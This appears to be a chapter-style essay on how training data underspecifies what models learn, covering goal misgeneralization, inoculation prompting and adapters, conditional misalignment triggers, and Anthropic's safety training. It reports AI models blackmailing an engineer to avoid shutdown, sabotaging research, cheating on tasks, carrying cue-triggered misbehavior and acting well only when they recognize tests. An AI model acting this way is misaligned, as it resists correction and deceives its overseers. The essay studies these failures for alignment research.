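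*CoinRun* tested the group's algorithm, ACE, on that game. After normal training, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and received no rewards there. ACE compared what the agent saw with the earlier rewards and produced two possible reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person looked at an image of a high-scoring situation for each and picked the coin. The agent then trained on that reward function and got the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary agent. Another version, which pursued the average of the two rewards without a human choice, got the coin in 65.4% of levels.

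The paper's claim to have solved goal misgeneralization in CoinRun is somewhat overstated, since the better agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The researchers also knew in advance which two goals the algorithm should find, and the algorithm was proprietary. Still, one bit of human feedback made a noticeable difference because the system had already identified which question to ask.

Members of the group later returned to image and text classifiers. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) address cases where the shortcut fits the training labels perfectly. They point out that much existing work assumes some labeled counterexamples, and that without any, the correct generalization is underspecified. Their method learns several concepts that fit the labels and encourages selective disagreement among them.

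All these methods need someone who can recognize the right answer. In the diamond example, a search for disagreement might find a case where the honest reporter and the human simulator give different answers, but the person labeling it would choose the simulator's. Developers could still treat the disagreement as a warning and reject any plan on which the two reporters differ.

### Learning the exception separately

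A learner may keep most of the wrong rule even after seeing a correctly labeled example that contradicts it. Suppose, as before, that the white-pixel rule takes 100 bits to describe and the dog rule takes 1,000. The learner could keep the white-pixel rule and memorize each husky on grass as an exception. Picking out one photo among roughly 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the learner could store up to 90 exceptions before the dog rule became the shorter description.

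The added photos may also share another feature, such as a logo that their photographer puts in the corner. A model can then learn to answer "husky" whenever a photo has snow or a logo. That rule fits all the old and new photos but fails on a husky on grass without a logo. Photos from many photographers would rule it out.

Something similar can happen in language models, with worse consequences. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples associated with some trait that all contained a cue, such as a particular user name. By themselves, these examples had little or no effect on answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers added clean examples of the same task, without the cue or the trait, the models learned to show the trait when the cue was present. In an experiment with a harmless trait, answering in German, adding the clean examples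 raised the rate of German answers from 0% to 72% on prompts with the cue, while the rate on prompts without it stayed at 0%.

The clean examples disambiguated the original ones, in which the task and the cue always appeared together and the trait might have gone with either. Clarke and colleagues suggest that regularization favors the task because it is a much larger feature than a name and needs a smaller weight, as happened with white pixels on a scale from 0 to 10. Ordinary questions don't involve the task, so the trait doesn't appear in the answers. In the clean examples, the task appears without the trait, which makes the cue the better explanation. Their regression model of this process represents the penalty as a number of imaginary examples without the trait, using the same equivalence between data and penalties.

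The effect also occurred in a small image classifier and, at lower rates, with misaligned behavior. Clean data that closely resembled the original task had the strongest effect, while unrelated data often had none. The language models had only 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers built the datasets to test the idea, so it isn't clear how often the effect occurs by accident.

Developers therefore can't judge a set of examples without knowing what else the model will train on. Adding good examples may also limit bad behavior to certain prompts instead of removing it. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which mixing in harmless data stopped misalignment on ordinary prompts but not on prompts that resembled the bad training examples. This is a reason to be cautious about the good answers that did well in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison of defenses, because a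 model can pass 24 general questions and still misbehave when a prompt contains a cue that triggers the bad behavior.

The amount of good data is also a constraint. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways to prevent emergent misalignment and similar problems with limited alignment data. It found a consistent tradeoff between improving a model's capabilities and keeping it aligned.

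### Examples that look like tests

The most important disambiguating examples for a capable AI would be situations in which it could do serious harm, such as by disabling its own monitoring. These situations are rare in ordinary training, but developers can write them as scenarios and train the model on the right response, much as Anthropic has done with ethical dilemmas.

A model trained on staged scenarios may learn to recognize them. At least two rules fit this training: always behave well, or behave well only when the situation looks staged. Because every training scenario is staged, both rules score perfectly no matter how many scenarios the developers write. To separate the rules, developers would need examples in which the model has a real opportunity to do harm and doesn't think it is being tested, but they can't safely collect many of those.

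Work on translating Claude Opus 4.6's activations showed that models notice tests, sometimes without mentioning it. Some researchers suspect that an attempt to train an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, directly on important decisions made it more aware of being tested. Another possible explanation is that its pretraining data contained similar tests.

Models' ability to recognize tests would matter less if they often mistook real decisions for tests. A model that suspected a test whenever a decision was unusual and important would behave well in exactly the cases developers worry about. But this protection depends on the model's mistakes, and a more capable model will probably make fewer of them.

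Developers can make scenarios harder to recognize as artificial by varying details that don't affect the right answer, such as the length, the writing style, the type of task and how dramatic the situation is. They can also mix in records of real work. This removes some cues, just as including photos from many photographers would make one photographer's logo useless as a cue. But the harm in a scenario still isn't real, and a model with access to outside systems might be able to check that.

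## Prompts and stated reasons in language model training

Developers can change what a language model learns from an answer by changing the instructions in front of it or the explanation inside it. They can keep the usual training objective, which is the log loss averaged over the answer's tokens:

L = −(1/n) × [ln p(t₁ | prompt) + … + ln p(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the answer. The loss covers only these tokens, but the prompt affects how probable each one is. Developers make use of this with an inoculation prompt, which is an instruction to show an unwanted trait. They add it to the training data and leave it out when they use the model.

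### Spanish answers in capital letters

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to simple math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers, then gave it 100 ordinary chat prompts unrelated to math. The model used Spanish and capital letters there too.

Suppose the developers want the model to learn the capital letters but not the Spanish, when every training answer has both. Tan and colleagues put "You always speak in Spanish." in front of each training problem, left the answers unchanged, and removed the instruction for the test. The model then almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals, though this training included no examples of either combination.

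The method also worked when the traits occurred in different examples. When half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, ordinary training produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. Adding the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

The results can depend on the wording of the test prompt. In a replication with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the version inoculated against Spanish gave English answers in capitals 35% of the time when the test prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." The figure rose to 75% with "Be concise." added to the prompt.

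### Why asking for a trait can keep a model from learning it

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that training changes a model less when the model already gives the answer a high probability. Suppose a model gives Spanish a probability of 1% under a neutral prompt and 95% after an instruction to speak Spanish. With two options, the slope of the log loss with respect to the log odds of the correct option is p − 1, where p is the probability of that option. Each example therefore pushes the model toward Spanish with a strength of 0.99 under the neutral prompt, but only 0.05 after the instruction. The push toward capital letters stays strong because the prompt has no instruction to use them.

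Another experiment supports this. Tan and colleagues first trained the Qwen model to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob". They then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice.", and it kept speaking Spanish as Bob. When the prompt for the German answers was "You are a helpful assistant." instead, the model began to speak German as Bob too. "You are Alice." did not prevent this if the researchers skipped the first stage, so the prompt worked only once the model associated Alice with German. The effect was weaker in a version where Alice was associated with capital letters.

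The instruction may also work in a second way. It makes the training prompts less like the prompts the model will receive in use, so training may have less effect on its answers in use. This would limit the spread of every trait, including the wanted ones, and tie them to the training prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) cites earlier work arguing that fixed training prompts can have this effect on any trait. This effect could also explain why inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it somewhat worse at learning capitals.

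### Inoculation against emergent misalignment

Tan and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Their three datasets contained insecure code, solutions that cheat on their tests, and unpopular but harmless tastes in art and music, such as enjoying out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases. When tested without the prompt, the models still showed the narrow behavior they had learned, such as writing insecure code.

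The prompt has to describe the trait. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one that only mentioned writing code did not. Small differences in wording also mattered. Prompts that mentioned malice removed almost all the misalignment from insecure code, while prompts that only mentioned being evil were somewhat less effective. This sensitivity to wording may be one reason an inoculation prompt removed less than half of the broad misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison of defenses.

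Developers don't always need to know which examples are bad. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure-code examples that contained a trigger and 6,000 secure-code examples that didn't. Throughout training, they told the model that it was evil only when the user's message contained "an unusual token". This largely stopped the trigger from working later, even though the instruction didn't identify the token.

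Anthropic has used inoculation prompts in reinforcement learning for its own models. Riché and colleagues cite a resulting 75% to 90% reduction in the misalignment that comes from learning to cheat on tasks. They also list a risk specific to reinforcement learning. The model generates its own training answers, so an instruction to cheat can lead it to try more ways of cheating.

### Traits that return under certain prompts

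Inoculation often hides a trait instead of removing it. Tan and colleagues inoculated models while training them on insecure code, and found that the prompt "You write secure code" could still bring out broad misalignment.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically. Their inoculated models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when given a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt, even one that was harmless or meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but still present when the models were trained on their own answers or on answers that included reasoning.

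Other defenses had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat answers. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to at most 2.1% of ordinary questions. The rate rose to 43.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code examples. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for these Python-string prompts was still 31.2%. Dubiński and colleagues think these defenses may still be worth using, because they often reduce misbehavior on the triggering prompts too.

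This is another case of underspecified training data. If every bad example comes with the same instruction, the examples don't determine whether the trait depends on the instruction's meaning, its sentence structure or a single word in it.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026) addresses this by changing the contexts of a small set of clean training examples. The method, stratified inoculation prompting, narrows the range of prompts that bring out the unwanted behavior. It also lowered rates of emergent misalignment in all of the paper's experiments on harmful advice. Clarke and colleagues had found that clean data can accidentally attach a bad trait to a cue. In one variant of the newer method, the researchers chose the cue, tying the behavior mainly to a password.

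### Inoculation adapters

An inoculation prompt can work only if the model will do what it asks. A model that refuses to write hate speech will also refuse when the prompt requests it, so hateful training answers remain unexpected. Riché and colleagues get around this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model or remove. Their method has three steps:

1. Train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
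2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the data that contain both wanted and unwanted traits.
3. Remove the first adapter and use the model with the second.

During the second step, the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, so the second has less reason to learn it.

One test trained the model on French text written in a simple cipher, which moves the first letter of each word forward by seven places in the alphabet, the second by eight, the third by nine and so on, so "oui" becomes "vcr". The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not to write in cipher. Prompting couldn't inoculate against the cipher because the model didn't know how to write in it. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although this training included no ordinary French words.

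Riché and colleagues ran nine experiments with models from five families. On average, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompts did, but it also preserved less of the wanted traits. Versions that let the model learn how strongly to apply the first adapter preserved more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The confidence intervals are wide, so it isn't clear how much better the adapters are.

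Adapters have a more convincing advantage in that they leave fewer accidental triggers. In three experiments, Riché and colleagues tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. These prompts brought back the unwanted trait in models trained with inoculation prompts, but the basic adapter added no new triggers. An automated auditor searching for other harmful prompts found none that worked better on the adapter-trained models than on the original model, though the researchers consider this search weak evidence. One of the adjustable-strength versions did have several clear triggers.

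The difference may arise because users can easily write something similar to an inoculation prompt but cannot use text to reattach an adapter that the developers have removed.

### Inoculation midtraining

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid accidental triggers by inventing a word. They added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model and gave it a meaning through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained the model on about 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave only in a special mode named by the new token. The documents explained that the mode existed for safety research.

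After some ordinary chat training, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 examples of risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that placed it in the special mode. When they tested the model without the new token, it gave bad advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model without the special documents. On other safety tests, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 41% to 17%. The model still picked up harmless traits from the same examples, such as answering in German.

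An ordinary inoculation prompt did better on risky advice and about as well on the other tests, without the expense of midtraining. The new word didn't solve the problem of accidental triggers either:

| System prompt in the test | Risky advice | Misaligned answers on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
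| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

None of these prompts contains the new token, but "quarantine" undid almost all of the benefit. All four prompts had produced almost no misalignment before the model trained on risky advice.

The meaning of the documents accounted for only part of the effect. Documents in which the special mode made an AI talk about baking or another harmless topic reduced misalignment on the other tests by an average of 13 percentage points. More documents didn't always help. In a separate series of runs, the rate of risky advice was 26% with 300 million tokens of documents and 38% with 1.8 billion. Each document describes bad behavior and restricts it to the special mode, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that with more training on them, the model learned the description better than the restriction. The same method didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter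 model and had mixed results on one with 550 billion.

The method did better than inoculation prompting in one reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded only dangerous advice. Models midtrained on documents about several kinds of misbehavior showed almost no misalignment outside the special mode in any run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. But inoculation prompting did better when the reward also depended on following formatting instructions. The midtrained models became more likely to misbehave when a question included such instructions.

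### Refusals without reasons

Inoculation prompts limit what a model learns from bad examples. Anthropic's researchers had the opposite problem because their good examples taught too little. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how they changed safety training after a 2025 study in which AI models sometimes blackmailed people. In the best-known scenario, an AI agent reads in company emails that it will be shut down and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, *Teaching Claude why*.

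The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behavior, but concluded that it mostly came from pretraining. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do.

They first tried training on situations very similar to the tests. They generated scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, had Claude Sonnet 4 respond, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it didn't take the opportunity. Training on these transcripts reduced its average rate of misaligned behavior across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%.

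Next, they added instructions to the system prompt when they generated the answers. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about an AI's role, be transparent and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. The new answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas earlier ones had often ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on the new answers cut the rate to about 3%.

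Deleting the instructions does the reverse of inoculation, in which a prompt makes a bad trait more expected during training so that the model learns less of it. Without the instructions, the ethical reasoning was less expected, so the model had more to learn. In another variant, the researchers put an instruction to be ruthless before very well-behaved answers. They report that this reduced misalignment further, as expected if a model learns more from answers that its prompt makes unlikely.

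Stated reasons also give the training loss more text to score. A transcript in which an AI silently ignores an opportunity for blackmail fits many rules, such as "don't harm people", "finish the assigned task first" or "don't notice the affair". If the AI also explains that blackmail would violate someone's privacy and that the company has the right to shut it down, a model following a rule unrelated to those reasons would have trouble predicting the explanation. The explanation works like many extra labels on the same example.

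The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the added instructions may also have improved the answers in other ways, such as by making them more cautious or more open about uncertainty. It shows that much in an answer besides the final decision matters, but not exactly which part.

### Advice to people in dilemmas

The researchers then built a training set that looked much less like the test. In each conversation, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. One user, who protects a power grid from cyberattacks, asks whether automated defenses should have more freedom to act without human approval. The assistant has no tools and nothing of its own at stake.

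| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Good behavior in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice therefore worked as well as a test-like set about 28 times as large. The quality of the answers was essential. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles in view. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training.

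Anthropic also ran an older version of its automated alignment assessment, which covers many kinds of bad behavior. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, ahead of both models trained on test-like scenarios with reasoning. Anthropic says that training on prompts very similar to the test didn't improve results on this assessment.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, shows the same difference. It was trained on the test-like scenarios and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on those scenarios. This comparison is less controlled because the two models differ in many other ways.

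### Documents and stories about the intended character

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out principles for how the company's models should think and behave. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about it in the style of pretraining text, including blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They also generated stories in which AIs behaved well. Few of the stories involved anything like blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

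They trained base models, which had only been pretrained, on this material and then on a small set of ordinary chats. Training on a large set of documents with an emphasis on stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate covers only blackmail, and it is higher than in the advice experiments partly because these models had received much less safety training. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misaligned behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

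Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from conversations. Kutasov and colleagues rewrote each document as a user's question and the assistant's answer, and models trained on these versions recalled fewer facts and made up more of them. The researchers suspect that a model is used to absorbing facts from documents, while a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

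It is unclear which features of the stories matter. Many of the stories showed characters setting healthy boundaries or handling criticism calmly, but any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

### Do the effects survive reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning comes after this training and could undo its effects. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only ordinary training. The other three were also trained on the constitution documents, and two of those were trained on carefully written conversations as well. The researchers then trained all four with rewards for avoiding harm. The versions that started out better aligned remained so throughout, both in avoiding bad behavior and in showing admirable behavior.

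That is encouraging, but the rewards pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. The researchers say they are not claiming that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less favorable result from a different kind of reinforcement learning. It builds on *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which found that training on documents about misaligned AIs made models behave worse and that training on documents about aligned AIs could make them behave better. OpenAI trained one model on about 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that make good choices, and another on a similar amount about AIs that make bad ones. It then trained both models, and a third trained on neither set, on math, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

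On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected, but by small margins. The difference mostly disappeared on more realistic conversations, where both models trained on the documents scored at least as well as the third. On one of these tests, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. On tasks where the models acted as agents, all three had about the same average score.

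Several differences could explain why Anthropic had more success. Its documents described one character in detail, the later training reinforced that character, and the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness. OpenAI used fictional scenarios about AIs in general and followed them with training on unrelated skills. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

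Rewards can also make good behavior more general. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues got a smaller benefit from making their reinforcement learning more varied by adding tool descriptions and more complicated system prompts to ordinary conversations. The tools were never useful for the task, but the model improved somewhat faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests.

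### A specified generalization or a pretrained bias?

The equal-loss argument still applies to all these methods. A model that would blackmail an engineer can have the same loss on the advice data as one that wouldn't, if both give the same advice. The good results must therefore depend on inductive bias, which most likely comes from pretraining. In human writing, people who argue thoughtfully against wrongdoing probably commit it less often, and a model that has learned this pattern may connect giving good advice with behaving well. A network without pretraining could learn very little about blackmail from 3 million tokens about copyright disputes and power grids.

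Anthropic's explanation also relies on such connections. Kutasov and colleagues hoped that if the model learned about Claude's character in detail from documents, later training on a few parts of that character would bring out the rest. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, with good examples instead of bad ones.

Even so, the developers did more than rely on the bias they already had, because they used documents describing what the model should be like to adjust the prior. For example, ordinary chat data fit the rule "behave well everywhere" and the rule "behave well only in conversations without tools" equally well. If training on the documents changes the odds from 4 to 1 against the first rule to 4 to 1 in its favor, the chat data will leave the new odds unchanged.

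But the model may not interpret such writing as intended. In Christiano's proposal, people make predictions from the background text, so the text can affect the result only through what they conclude from it, whereas in document training the result depends on what the network infers. OpenAI's documents about bad AIs sometimes led to better behavior than its documents about good ones. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have drawn the model's attention to alignment, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

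Developers can influence how a model generalizes by writing training documents, but they have to test what it learned. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and say they don't fully understand why the best ones worked.

### Recognizing the tests

The results may only show that the models became better at recognizing tests. OpenAI raises this possibility for training on documents about AI safety in general, since these often discuss how researchers test AIs.

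Pretraining of the experimental models ended before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so the pretraining data couldn't have included these particular scenarios. The models could still have recognized that the situation looked artificial. This concern applies especially to training on test-like scenarios. It applies less to the advice data, because those conversations resemble ordinary requests for help. The better results on the broader assessment are also evidence against the idea that the model had only learned to recognize blackmail tests, but that assessment consists of tests too.

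Transcripts provide some further evidence. Before the advice training, a model called blackmail "an ethical gray area" in one response and went ahead because the stakes were high. Afterward, a model in the same scenario listed five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and a violation of privacy, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company. Its reasoning concerned the people involved and didn't mention a test. However, models can detect tests without mentioning them, and the researchers chose these few examples.

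### Reciting principles and acting on them

A model could also learn to recite the constitution without being guided by it. Kutasov and colleagues tested for this by comparing models trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents. Models that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had partly internalized the content.

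The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because reading more documents could improve memory and behavior separately. The researchers also mention that reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving scores on the open-ended questions.

Models also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". This difference remained after the researchers added conversations in which the assistant gave answers in line with the constitution, and it was present even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models don't fully identify with the character the documents describe.

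This could affect how a model acts as well as what it says about itself. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Businesses that build products on a model often give the assistant a different name, so developers would need to know that the intended behavior carries over to those names.
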